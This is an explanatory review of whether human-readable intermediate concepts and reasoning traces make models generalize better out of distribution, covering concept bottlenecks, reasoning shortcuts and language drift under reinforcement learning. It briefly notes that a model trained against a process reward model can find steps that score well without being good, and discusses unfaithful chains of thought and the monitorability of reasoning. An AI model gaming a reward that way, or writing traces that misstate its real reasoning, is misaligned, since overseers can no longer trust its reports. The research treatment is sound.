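# Does forcing human-legible internal concepts change how models generalize out of distribution?

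## The question, the four methods and what counts as an answer

An image classifier is a neural network that labels photographs, for example with the species of a bird. It learns from labelled examples, and training strengthens any pattern that helps to predict the label. If every robin in the training photographs appears against the sky, the network can score well by using sky as evidence for "robin", without encoding much about robins. It may then label a robin on grass as a species that appeared only on grass in training. Researchers use the term *shortcut* for a feature, like the background here, that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. Inputs of the same kind as the training data are *in distribution*, and inputs that differ systematically from it are *out of distribution*.

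Making networks bigger has not solved the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text. One task was to tell urban from country cars in pictures where the background and a second object (such as a traffic light or a cow) could both be misleading. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard recognition benchmark, but only 0.05 with accuracy on the hardest group of car pictures. The largest of these models has 3.6 billion parameters, so the result does not directly cover the much larger systems behind current chatbots.

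One proposed way to make a bird classifier rely less on the background is to have it predict wing colour and beak shape first, then pick the species from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that this might work because many species share a wing colour. Black-winged birds therefore appear in training against many backgrounds, so the background predicts wing colour less well than it predicts species. The researchers found that these models made fewer errors than an ordinary classifier when the backgrounds were changed, but would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

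But this approach could also fail, because nothing in the setup prevents the network from predicting "red breast" from the sky. A person checking the concepts would then see a sensible description of a robin, even though it came from the wrong part of the picture. We therefore need experiments to find out whether human-readable intermediate steps make a model more robust out of distribution or just give it new ways to fail.

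### Four ways of imposing human concepts

In a *concept bottleneck model*, people choose a list of concepts and label the training data with them. The model predicts each concept and computes its answer from those predictions alone. The bird model of Koh, Nguyen and colleagues uses 112 yes-or-no attributes to distinguish 200 species. Their medical model grades knee arthritis from x-rays by first predicting ten variables that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who spots a wrong prediction among the ten can replace it with the true value and recompute the grade. Papers call this *intervention*, but we use the plainer name *concept correction*.

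A *prototype network* decides by comparing an input with typical examples, or parts of examples, that it learned during training. Its explanations take the form "this patch resembles that patch". Because nobody has to list concepts in advance, it requires less labelling, but a learned part may not correspond to anything a person would name. The robustness tests in *Interpretable but Fragile* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) include PixPNet, a prototype network that ties its predictions to small regions of the image.

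The other two methods apply to language models and rely on two kinds of training. *Supervised fine-tuning* gives the model example texts and trains it to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the update as working token by token and pushing the model towards text that resembles the examples. *Reinforcement learning* samples the model's own responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and coding, the score can come from an automatic check of the answer. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) calls this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

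*Training on legible reasoning traces* uses either technique to produce a model that writes out readable steps before its answer. The text before the answer is the *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought. Fine-tuning on worked solutions constrains the trace by pushing the model towards steps like those in the examples, but reinforcement learning often rewards only the answer. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) points out that the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero model rewarded correct solutions regardless of what the traces contained. If such a model writes readable English, the readability comes from its earlier training.

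*Process supervision* puts the feedback on the steps themselves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it beside *outcome supervision* in two formulas. For an attempt with $n$ steps and final answer $y$, where $q_k$ is the score of step $k$ given the problem and the steps before it, they amount to

$$R_{\text{outcome}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the verifier accepts } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad R_{\text{process}}=q_1+q_2+\dots+q_n.$$

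The outcome reward is one or zero for the whole attempt, so it doesn't show which step of a failed attempt went wrong. The process reward is the sum of the scores for each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes how these scores come from human annotators, automated procedures or both. Developers usually train a second model to imitate them. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that this second model can be biased, and that the model being trained can find steps that score well without being good.

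Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks constrain variables inside the network, because the last stage receives only concept scores or similarity scores. Trace training and process supervision constrain the text the model produces, which is a weaker constraint. The layers that compute the final answer still have access to the question and to other information the network has computed from it, so a language model can write a tidy derivation and compute its answer in a different way.

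### Inside a concept bottleneck

Here $x$ is the photograph, $c$ is the list of true concept values and $y$ is the species. The model first predicts the concepts, $\hat c = g(x)$, and then predicts the species from them, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. The path is $x \to c \to y$, so the photograph affects the predicted species only through the predicted concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues compare three ways of training $g$ and $f$. $L_C$ measures the error on the concepts and $L_Y$ measures the error on the species.

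- *Independent*: $g$ learns to predict the concepts from photographs, and $f$ separately learns to predict species from the true concepts. At test time $f$ has to work with predicted concepts, which it never met in training.
- *Sequential*: $g$ learns first. Then $f$ learns from the concepts that $g$ predicts, mistakes included.
- *Joint*: both parts learn together by minimizing

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x^{(i)}),\,c^{(i)}\big)\Big].$$

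The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes concept errors. As $\lambda$ falls towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier, and as it grows without limit, training approaches the sequential mode. The bird experiments used $\lambda = 0.01$.

On ordinary bird photographs, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of birds, the joint model 20%, and a standard classifier 17.5%. The joint model closes most of the gap because training on the answer can change its concepts, which may then no longer match their names. On the x-rays, a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ got slightly worse when the researchers replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones. The independent model did best when they corrected all ten concepts. In the sequential and joint bird models, $f$ receives a real-valued score for each concept instead of a yes or no, and that score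 can encode more than whether the concept is present. *Leakage* is information about the answer that predicted concept values carry beyond what the true concepts contain.

### Kinds of shift

"Out of distribution" covers several situations. The robin on grass is a *reversed shortcut*, in which the experimenter plants a cue in the training data and breaks or reverses its link with the answer at test time. This test is harsh and artificial, but it shows which cue the model relied on.

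A *changed mix of subgroups* is milder, since every combination occurs in training and only the proportions change. Researchers usually report accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. In *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, a classifier for toxic online comments was right 92.2% of the time on average and 56.0% of the time on its worst demographic subgroup. *WILDS* also includes the *new site*, where the test data come from a place that training never covered. A model that detects tumours in tissue slides scored 93.2% on slides from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% on those from another hospital.

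*Corrupted input* means noise, blur or bad light on otherwise familiar pictures. Its strength matters as much as its type. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained many models on handwritten digits with little or no noise and tested them at ten noise levels. The models that did best at level four lost more than 10% of accuracy on average at level five, so a test at only one strength can misidentify the most robust model.

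Out-of-distribution tests for language models usually use problems that are longer or harder than any in training, or that have a different structure. For example, Valmeekam and colleagues train small models to find paths through mazes without loops, then test them on cave-like mazes with loops.

Success under one of these shifts is weak evidence of success under the others. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues cite models that handle corrupted images but fail on images from another dataset. They also cite a method that improved results on a standard image benchmark but consistently worsened them on satellite images.

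### Legible, valid and faithful

A trace is *legible* if a person can read and follow it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, state that legibility is separate from quality, so a confused trace full of wrong turns is still legible if a reader can follow it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that earlier work defines the word inconsistently. A trace is *valid* if its steps are a correct derivation for the problem at hand. Validity is hard to check in ordinary prose, so Valmeekam and colleagues use mazes, where the trace is the log of a known search algorithm and a program can check it. A trace is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. As Emmons and colleagues note, nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet read that computation well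 enough to compare it with the trace.

An example in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) shows how legibility, validity and faithfulness differ. A model working on a competition geometry problem wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and would check again. Later it wrote that the error might lie in the coordinates of point A. The two lines are equally legible. To estimate the effect of each, the researchers restarted the model many times from successive points in the trace and counted how often it reached its original final answer. The first line announced a check but had no measurable effect on the answer, which is a reason to doubt that it was faithful. The second exposed a sign error and raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to about 94%. Until then the derivation was readable but not valid.

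Faithfulness and legibility tend to occur together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone raised legibility scores by 1.5 points, and training for correct answers alone lowered them by 2.1.

### What would count as an answer

The obvious experiment, comparing a bottleneck model with an ordinary classifier on shifted test data, is flawed because the two models were trained on different information. The bottleneck model had 112 concept labels along with each species label, while the ordinary classifier had only the species label.

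Extra labels can help without any bottleneck. They push the network's shared layers towards features that black-winged birds have in common, which may improve whatever the network computes from those layers. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues ran the relevant control on ordinary photographs, using a "multitask" network that predicts concepts and species side by side, $c \leftarrow x \rightarrow y$, without using one to predict the other. Its species error was 16.2%, lower than the standard classifier's 17.5% and any bottleneck model's. Their table for the changed backgrounds has no multitask row, so the bottleneck models' advantage there could come from the bottleneck, the labels or both. A multitask network might well fail when the background changes, because it keeps a direct path from background to species, but this is an untested guess.

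The researchers cleaned this dataset's labels by majority vote, so all birds of a species share the same attributes. The labels therefore add no information about an individual photograph beyond its species. They do show which species resemble each other, and a network can benefit from that information in many ways.

So the first requirement is a *matched control*, a model with the same data, labels and starting network that lacks only the constraint. The language-model methods need one too. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines process supervision as the same attempts that outcome supervision uses, plus a label marking each step as valid or invalid. A fair comparison has to account for that additional information. Valmeekam and colleagues build a control by swapping traces between maze problems, which keeps the format but removes each trace's connection to its maze.

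Unmatched comparisons have misled this field before. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) observes that the experiments behind the popular slogan "fine-tuning memorizes, reinforcement learning generalizes" differed widely in their conditions; one of the best known did not use long reasoning traces in training. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that fine-tuning generalizes as well as reinforcement learning when given enough data from a suitable source.

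A study should also report accuracy both in and out of distribution. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) documents a strong correlation between the two, so a model that improves out of distribution may simply be more accurate overall. The constraint has made it more robust only if the gain exceeds what its in-distribution accuracy would predict. A drop in accuracy out of distribution may also partly reflect a harder test set. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues give the example of a program that finds heads of wheat in field photographs. Where wheat grows more densely, the heads are harder to tell apart, so accuracy would be lower even for a program trained on those fields. The researchers therefore prefer, where the data allow, to keep the test set fixed and vary the training data.

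The last requirement is concept accuracy under the same shift. A model can name the right species from the wrong attributes, which makes its explanation false when someone is most likely to consult it. Good concept accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee accuracy under the shift, because the concept predictor can also use shortcuts. With changed backgrounds, the bottleneck models of Koh, Nguyen and colleagues got about 7% of attributes wrong, or roughly eight per bird. The models they trained and tested on ordinary photographs got about 3% wrong, or fewer than four. The table omits the first set of models' error on their training backgrounds, so it does not show how much the shift itself raised the error. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) also found that concept predictions became markedly more uncertain when they added noise to bird images.

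Whether bottleneck models appear robust can depend on what is measured. Zhang and colleagues discuss two earlier studies of deliberately altered inputs. One measured the final class and found bottlenecks more robust, while the other measured the concepts and found them fragile. In their own comparison, which used a shared starting network and artificially generated bird images, the bottleneck model held up better than the standard one when the attack changed the generator's general settings, and worse when it changed the concepts used to generate the bird. They added their bottlenecks to already trained networks, and models that learn the concepts from the start may behave differently.

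## What theory predicts

A bottleneck model can give accurate answers from inaccurate concepts, or the reverse. A short inequality shows how far the error in one limits the error in the other, and when a bird classifier should stay accurate if the background changes.

### When stable concepts help

Koh and colleagues cautiously suggest that a bottleneck model might keep working when the relation between background and answer changes, if the relation between concepts and answer stays fixed. For example, a robin has a red breast whether it is seen against grass or sky.

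Take a task with a numerical answer, such as the arthritis grade. As before, $y$ is the true answer, $c$ the true concept values, $g(x)$ the predicted concepts and $f$ the final stage. Adding and subtracting $f(c)$ splits the model's error in two:

$$f(g(x)) - y = \big[f(c) - y\big] + \big[f(g(x)) - f(c)\big].$$

The second bracket is the damage that wrong concepts do to the answer, and it depends on how sharply $f$ reacts to its inputs. A function has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than $L$ times that distance, so that $|f(a)-f(b)| \le L\,\lVert a-b\rVert$. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, which gives

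$$|f(g(x)) - y| \;\le\; |f(c) - y| + L\,\lVert g(x) - c\rVert.$$

Suppose $f$ adds up ten concept scores with a weight of 0.1 each. Then $L$ is $\sqrt{10 \times 0.1^2}$, or about 0.32. If all ten predictions are too high by 0.5, the distance between predicted and true concepts is about 1.58, so the errors can move the grade by at most 0.5, which is exactly how much they move it here. When the answer is a species, the same reasoning applies to the score that $f$ gives each species. The model predicts the same species as it would from the true concepts as long as $L\,\lVert g(x)-c\rVert$ is less than half the gap between the top two scores.

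The derivation doesn't depend on where $x$ came from, so the inequality also holds for inputs outside the training distribution. On a test set with new backgrounds, the first term on the right is the error $f$ would make with perfect concepts, and the second is $L$ times the model's concept error on that set. The invariance argument applies only to the first term.

As an example of failed concept detection, suppose that only robins have red breasts, that $f$ outputs "robin" whenever $g$ detects a red breast, and that training shows robins against the sky and all other birds on grass. Then $f(c)=y$ for every bird, so the first term is zero, and $L$ is 1. If $g$ has learned to detect sky instead, then on a test set that swaps the backgrounds it will be wrong about whether each bird has a red breast. The second term is then 1, and the model misclassifies every bird. An ordinary classifier that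 relied on the sky would make the same errors, so the bottleneck doesn't improve generalization here. It only moves the shortcut from predicting the species to detecting the concept.

Whether $g$ picks up the shortcut depends partly on how well the shortcut predicts the concept in training. Koh and colleagues built a dataset to test this, in which each of the 200 species has its own kind of background during training and each attribute occurs in at least ten species. If all species have equally many photographs, the correlation between a species and its background is 1. The correlation between that background and one of the species' attributes is about 0.31 if ten species share the attribute, and 0.07 if a hundred do.

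Together, these weak correlations are still enough to predict the attributes, because the background determines the species and, in this dataset, the species determines the attributes. A network that recognized all 200 kinds of background could therefore predict all 112 attributes perfectly in training without using a single pixel of the bird. This would only take more learning, because each attribute goes with ten or more backgrounds, while each species goes with one. The case for wing colour is therefore a guess about what is easier for networks to learn, which only an experiment can settle.

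The first term can grow too. Koh and colleagues imagine that swelling of the knee correlates strongly with arthritis without causing it. A bottleneck model would use swelling, since training requires only that the concepts predict the answer. In a clinic where knees swell for other reasons, the model would then give wrong grades even if it detected swelling perfectly. A shift can also bring combinations of concepts that were rare in training, and $f$ may be inaccurate on those even if the true relation between concepts and answer has not changed.

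Correcting the concepts replaces $g(x)$ with $c$, which removes the second term and leaves $|f(c)-y|$. On ordinary x-rays, correcting only two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grade that runs from 0 to 3. But training a joint model mainly on the answer can make the left-hand side small while both terms on the right stay large, because $f$ adapts to distorted concept scores, including any leakage in them. That would explain why replacing predicted concepts with true ones made one of the x-ray models slightly worse.

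The inequality also sets only an upper limit on error, so an ordinary classifier, which has no such limit, may still have lower error on the shifted data.

### Fewer examples from the same distribution

Koh and colleagues also derive a result in which the bottleneck's advantage has a definite size. They assume that everything is linear:

$$x \sim N(0,\sigma_X^2 I_d), \qquad c = xB + \varepsilon_C, \qquad y = cb + \varepsilon_Y.$$

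The input is a list of $d$ random numbers. Each of the $k$ concepts is a weighted sum of these numbers plus noise of variance $\sigma_C^2$, and the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise of variance $\sigma_Y^2$. An independent bottleneck fits one regression from inputs to concepts and another from concepts to answer. The standard model fits a single regression from inputs to answer without using the concepts.

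*Excess error* is the amount by which a model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples $n$ grows, the two excess errors satisfy

$$\frac{\text{excess error of the bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_C^2+(k/d)\,\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2}.$$

The standard model estimates $d$ weights from answers that contain both kinds of noise, so its excess error is about $d(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2)/n$. The bottleneck's first stage learns from concept labels, which contain only the concept noise, and contributes about $d\sigma_C^2/n$ to the bottleneck's excess error. The answer noise affects only the $k$ weights of the second stage and adds at most about $k\sigma_Y^2/n$. Dividing one total by the other gives the bound.

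With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, $\sigma_Y^2=1$ and $\sigma_C^2=0.1$, the ratio is at most

$$\frac{0.1+0.01\times 1}{0.1+1}=0.1,$$

so the bottleneck has a tenth of the standard model's excess error. Noisier concepts shrink the advantage quickly. At $\sigma_C^2=1$ the bound is about 0.51, and at $\sigma_C^2=10$ it is 0.91. In other words, ten sharp measurements are worth a lot here and ten vague ones are worth little.

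A tenfold ratio may still mean a small difference in practice. The exact formulas in the paper's appendix can be used to calculate the error with limited data. With $\sigma_X^2=1$ and the other values from the first example, the lowest possible mean squared error is 1.1. With 2,000 training examples, the standard model's error is about 2.2 and the bottleneck's is about 1.2. With 100,000 examples, the errors are 1.111 and 1.101, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

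The theory therefore predicts that concepts reduce the amount of training data a model needs. On the knee x-rays, the sequential bottleneck matched the standard model with only about a quarter of the data. The bird experiments showed no comparable reduction. The standard and joint models were more accurate than the stricter bottlenecks at every amount of data, and the joint model had only a slight advantage when data were scarce. Radiologists assess the knee grade from the same measurements that the model uses as concepts, so the knee task is closer to the favourable case of few, informative concepts.

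None of this concerns distribution shift, since the proof assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution and includes no shortcut. With unlimited data, both models recover the same weights, $Bb$, and make identical predictions on every input, however unusual. With limited data, doubling the magnitude of every test input would quadruple both excess errors and leave their ratio unchanged. In this setting, a bottleneck could therefore look better on unfamiliar inputs simply because it had learned the familiar task more accurately. The comparison is also unequal because only the bottleneck gets the $k$ concept labels.

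### Right answers from wrong concepts

Both results so far assume labelled concepts, but many systems have to learn without those labels. A *neuro-symbolic predictor* uses a neural network to extract concepts, then applies fixed, human-written rules to compute the answer. Developers usually train it with labels only for the answers and expect the rules to make each concept take on its intended meaning.

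Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review why networks trained only on correct actions often fail to learn the intended concepts. In their example, a car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still stops whenever it should, so more examples of correct actions cannot expose the mistake. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will fail to stop for pedestrians during emergencies.

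The formal definition describes how the network translates true concepts into predicted ones. Let $f$ now be the fixed rule, and let

$$\alpha(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\mid c\big]$$

be the network's average prediction over all inputs whose true concepts are $c$. If the network is consistent, $\alpha(c)$ is just the list of concepts that it reports whenever the truth is $c$. The translation $\alpha$ is a *reasoning shortcut* if training could produce a network that has it, if it differs from the identity (the translation that leaves every concept as it is), and if

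$$f(\alpha(c)) = f(c) \quad\text{for every } c \text{ that occurs in the training data.}$$

The last condition covers only combinations that occur in training, so a model can still fail on new ones. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits one at a time and trains only on the sums of two pairs: 4 and 5 make 9, and 3 and 2 make 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Given 2 and 5, which it has seen separately but never together, it would add 4 and 6 and answer 10 instead of 7.

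Learning XOR from two bits shows the problem even when training includes every combination. XOR is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. A model that reads both bits backwards, with every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, always gets it right, because reversing two bits doesn't change whether they match. AND is 1 only if both bits are 1, and there the same reading fails on two of the four inputs:

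| True bits | Bits as read | XOR: correct / computed | AND: correct / computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

If all four inputs are equally common, accuracy is 100% on XOR and 50% on AND, while concept accuracy is 0% for both. Accuracy on AND would drop to 0% on a test set containing only inputs with matching bits. In the error inequality, the first term is zero for both tasks and the concept term is equally large. The concept errors cancel in XOR, so they can't be detected from training accuracy on XOR.

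Reading both bits backwards is one of many solutions. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, count them. If $S_y$ is the set of concept combinations that lead to answer $y$, a sufficiently flexible network can send each member of $S_y$ to any member of $S_y$, so the number of consistent translations with perfect answers is

$$\prod_y |S_y|^{|S_y|}.$$

In two-bit XOR, two combinations of bits give each answer, so $2^2\times 2^2=16$ translations of the bits preserve the answer. One is correct and 15 are wrong. With three bits, there are 65,536 such translations. If the same small network reads each bit separately, it can only read every bit correctly or read every bit backwards, which leaves two translations for two-bit XOR.

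Extra training signals reduce these numbers. One is a *reconstruction* penalty, which requires a second network to rebuild the input from the predicted concepts, so that the first cannot merge different inputs into one. Others are concept labels or a second task on the same inputs. Applying the counting rule to two-bit XOR gives the following numbers of solutions, including the correct one:

| Training signal | Network reads both bits together | Same network reads each bit separately |
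|---|---|---|
| XOR answers only | 16 | 2 |
| plus reconstruction | 4 | 2 |
| plus AND answers | 4 | 1 |
| plus concept labels for one combination per answer | 4 | 1 |
| plus those labels and reconstruction | 1 | 1 |
| plus concept labels for all four combinations | 1 | 1 |

Reconstruction needs no labels, but the network can still read both bits backwards, since the reversed bits contain all the information in the originals. Reconstruction is also hard to do well on complex images. AND answers rule out the backwards reading, but a network that reads both bits together can still confuse "0, 1" with "1, 0". Labelling every combination always works, but the number of labels it needs grows fastest. Marconato, Teso and Passerini note that this number is proportional to the number of combinations, which doubles with each added yes-or-no concept. Twenty concepts have more than a million combinations.

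Reading each part separately is much easier when the input divides into parts, as digits do. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic predictor on three-bit XOR until they had 30 models of each kind that answered almost perfectly. All of these models had learned a reasoning shortcut, even though the training data included every combination of bits and the networks received the true bits as input. When the researchers forced the networks to process each bit separately, none of the models learned a shortcut. Using three bits may have helped. If the same network reads every bit and swaps 0 and 1, the XOR answer changes with three bits but stays the same with two, so two-bit training would not penalize the swap.

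Separate reading may also fail when the training data leave out combinations. The same researchers trained models to add digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, always pairing even digits with even and odd with odd. Although the models read each digit separately, some had F1 scores (which count both missed and false detections) above 98 out of 100 on the sums but below 1 on the digits. In another experiment, models that learned sums and products together scored between 98 and 100 on the digits, while models that learned only sums scored almost zero.

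Theorems also show that low answer error guarantees low concept error if one network reads every part and no two inputs made of repeated parts (such as 3, 3 and 5, 5) share an answer. This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of parts, $k$, grows. The concept error is at most of the order of the $k$th root of the answer error, because a misread digit may go unnoticed unless the other digits are misread in the same way. With two digits, 1% wrong answers are compatible with 10% wrong concepts, up to a constant factor.

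Marconato, Vergari and colleagues also tested a real task, using frames from driving videos with 21 concepts per frame and four possible actions. Training on actions alone gave an F1 score of 71 for the actions and 39 for the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60 and lowered the action score to 68. The concepts were still far from reliable, and some of the labels were poor, especially those for turning left.

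An ordinary concept bottleneck is less prone to this problem because training compares each predicted concept with a label. Marconato and colleagues expect the problem to return when these labels are scarce.

### Reasoning text without feedback

A reasoning trace under outcome supervision is much like an unlabelled concept, because training checks only the answer and many different traces can precede the same one. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask how far traces can move away from human language under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

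They treat a model $\pi$ as a probability distribution over pairs of a trace $z$ and an answer $y$ for each prompt $x$. $P$ is the corresponding distribution for human writers, which nobody can compute but which serves as a fixed reference. *Language drift* is then

$$LD(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\Big].$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over prompts. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows as the model gives lower probability to things people might write. If the model gives one of them zero probability, the drift is infinite.

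The first theorem is that reinforcement learning on answers alone puts no upper limit on drift. The proof uses an extreme case in which the model's probability shifts, step by step, towards the trace a human would be least likely to write for each prompt, followed by the correct answer. The expected reward never falls, so every step counts as successful training, while the drift grows without limit.

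The second theorem puts a finite limit on how far supervised fine-tuning can move a model from human language, because fine-tuning must not worsen the model's fit to a fixed set of example texts. But the limit depends on the examples and the starting model, and it may be enormous. If the examples make some ordinary human sentence extremely improbable, the formula for the limit contains the inverse of that probability.

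Both theorems describe what training allows. Sullivan and Koller say that reinforcement learning does not by itself cause drift, and they cite earlier work in which it tended to find solutions close to the starting model. They hypothesize that drift appears when a model has to discover a new way of solving problems, and is small when training only brings out a skill the model already has.

To test this, the researchers trained three small models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with written solutions. The models were Llama and Gemma versions with about 1 billion parameters and a Qwen version with 1.5 billion. They trained each model with reinforcement learning and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, with five runs per method. They could not compute drift directly, so they measured how well other models could follow the traces. They cut each trace off at ten points,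 showed the fragment without the question to three small chat models, and checked how often those models guessed the trace's final answer.

| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Legibility gap | Gap at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

A negative gap means the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow. The last column compares checkpoints (saved stages of training) with similar accuracy, so a difference in skill does not easily explain the Llama and Gemma results.

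Qwen fits the hypothesis. Before training, its output already contained the right answer to about 61% of the problems, but it often failed to stop and went on to invent more questions. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3% by the same measure and had more to discover. But Qwen is only one exception among three models, and it was also the largest and by far the most accurate, so its size or skill could explain the difference just as well.

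The experiment also compares the two training methods only with each other, not with the models before training. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's tidy human solutions may have made traces clearer than they were at the start, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap between the methods comes from drift under reinforcement learning.

The traces are easy to read, so the more obvious loss is in validity. In one, a Llama model was asked what John pays a dog groomer who charges $100 and offers 30% off. It wrote that the total cost of the dog was $100, subtracted $30, and correctly concluded that the grooming cost $70. In another, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" and gave the correct answer, 23.

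Llama and Gemma models from different reinforcement learning runs also had more trouble following each other's traces than fine-tuned models did. Separate runs apparently produce models with different habits, which is a problem for using one model to check another's reasoning.

### Does limiting drift have to cost accuracy?

The third theorem has the most direct bearing on legibility constraints. For any limit $\epsilon$ on drift, there is a looser limit $\delta>\epsilon$ that allows a higher expected reward:

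$$\max_{LD(\pi)\le\delta} R(\pi) \;>\; \max_{LD(\pi)\le\epsilon} R(\pi).$$

Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot constrain drift without constraining reward, and that monitoring a model's reasoning may therefore conflict with its performance. In their proof, a perfect model puts all its probability on the best answer. People sometimes give other answers, so the perfect model assigns zero probability to something a person might write, and its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of the perfect model into any model within the drift limit raises that model's reward. If that model was already the best within the limit, the mixture must exceed the limit.

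The proof never requires the trace to change. Imagine a question whose accepted answer is 7. People write ordinary English and then answer 7 in 90% of cases and 8 in the rest, whatever they wrote before. Now take a model that writes exactly the same traces as people, but answers 7 with probability $q$. Its drift is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{q}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{1-q}.$$

The drift is 0 at $q=0.9$, about 0.14 at $q=0.99$, 0.37 at $q=0.999$ and 1.06 at $q=0.999999$. It goes to infinity as the model approaches perfect accuracy, even though the model's reasoning remains exactly as readable as a person's, because the measure treats the disappearance of human mistakes as a departure from human language.

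Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can lie entirely in the answers, but maintain that it still counts. They argue that if a model keeps writing human-like wrong reasoning on a problem that people usually get wrong, and then gives the right answer, it must be using the words in a new sense. That is a fair worry about whether the trace is faithful. But the model could instead write a correct derivation in plain English. People rarely do that for a hard problem, so doing it every time would also register as large drift, even though any expert could follow the derivation.

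The theorem also doesn't establish how much performance is lost, as the researchers point out. In the example, a drift limit of 1.06 loses one right answer in a million. The loss might be severe for another task, and the proof gives no way to tell which tasks those are. DeepSeek found that a penalty for mixing languages reduced performance, which is consistent with a real tradeoff between legibility and performance, but also with many other explanations.

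Sullivan and Koller also did not test the third theorem in their experiments. A useful test would limit drift in the trace alone and measure how much accuracy the model loses. It would also need problems unlike those in training, since the theorem and the experiments both concern performance on the kind of problem the models trained on. A limit that lowers reward on that kind of problem could raise or lower accuracy out of distribution.

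## Image experiments in which a shortcut is planted and reversed

Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds to test whether a network that has to predict wing colour learns it from the wing or from the scenery. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture from Places, a large collection of scenes sorted by type of location. They randomly assigned each species its own type of location, so in training all black-billed cuckoos appeared on forest paths. For the test, they shuffled the assignments, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops.

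| Model | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The standard model was the most accurate of the four on ordinary photographs and the least accurate on shuffled backgrounds, where its error was 13 to 15 percentage points higher than the bottleneck models'. That error was still well below the 99.5% expected from random guessing among 200 species, so the standard model was getting a good deal of information from the birds. The bottleneck models also did worse on shuffled backgrounds, misclassifying nearly half the test birds, at least twice the share they got wrong on ordinary photographs.

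Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to concepts being shared across species, and therefore across backgrounds. Another result in the table gives this explanation some support. Joint training lets the species labels adjust the concepts, which gave the joint model a four-point lead over the independent model on ordinary photographs. The lead disappeared on shuffled backgrounds, as would be expected if the species labels had added some background information to the concepts.

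The two columns don't show exactly how much error the shift adds, because they come from different sets of trained models, and a pasted bird may be easier or harder to recognize than a bird in its own surroundings. A cleaner baseline would be each model's error on birds pasted onto their training backgrounds. The experiment also lacks a multitask control, so the concept labels alone might explain the gap. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and expect the result to depend on the kind of shift as well as on the concepts.

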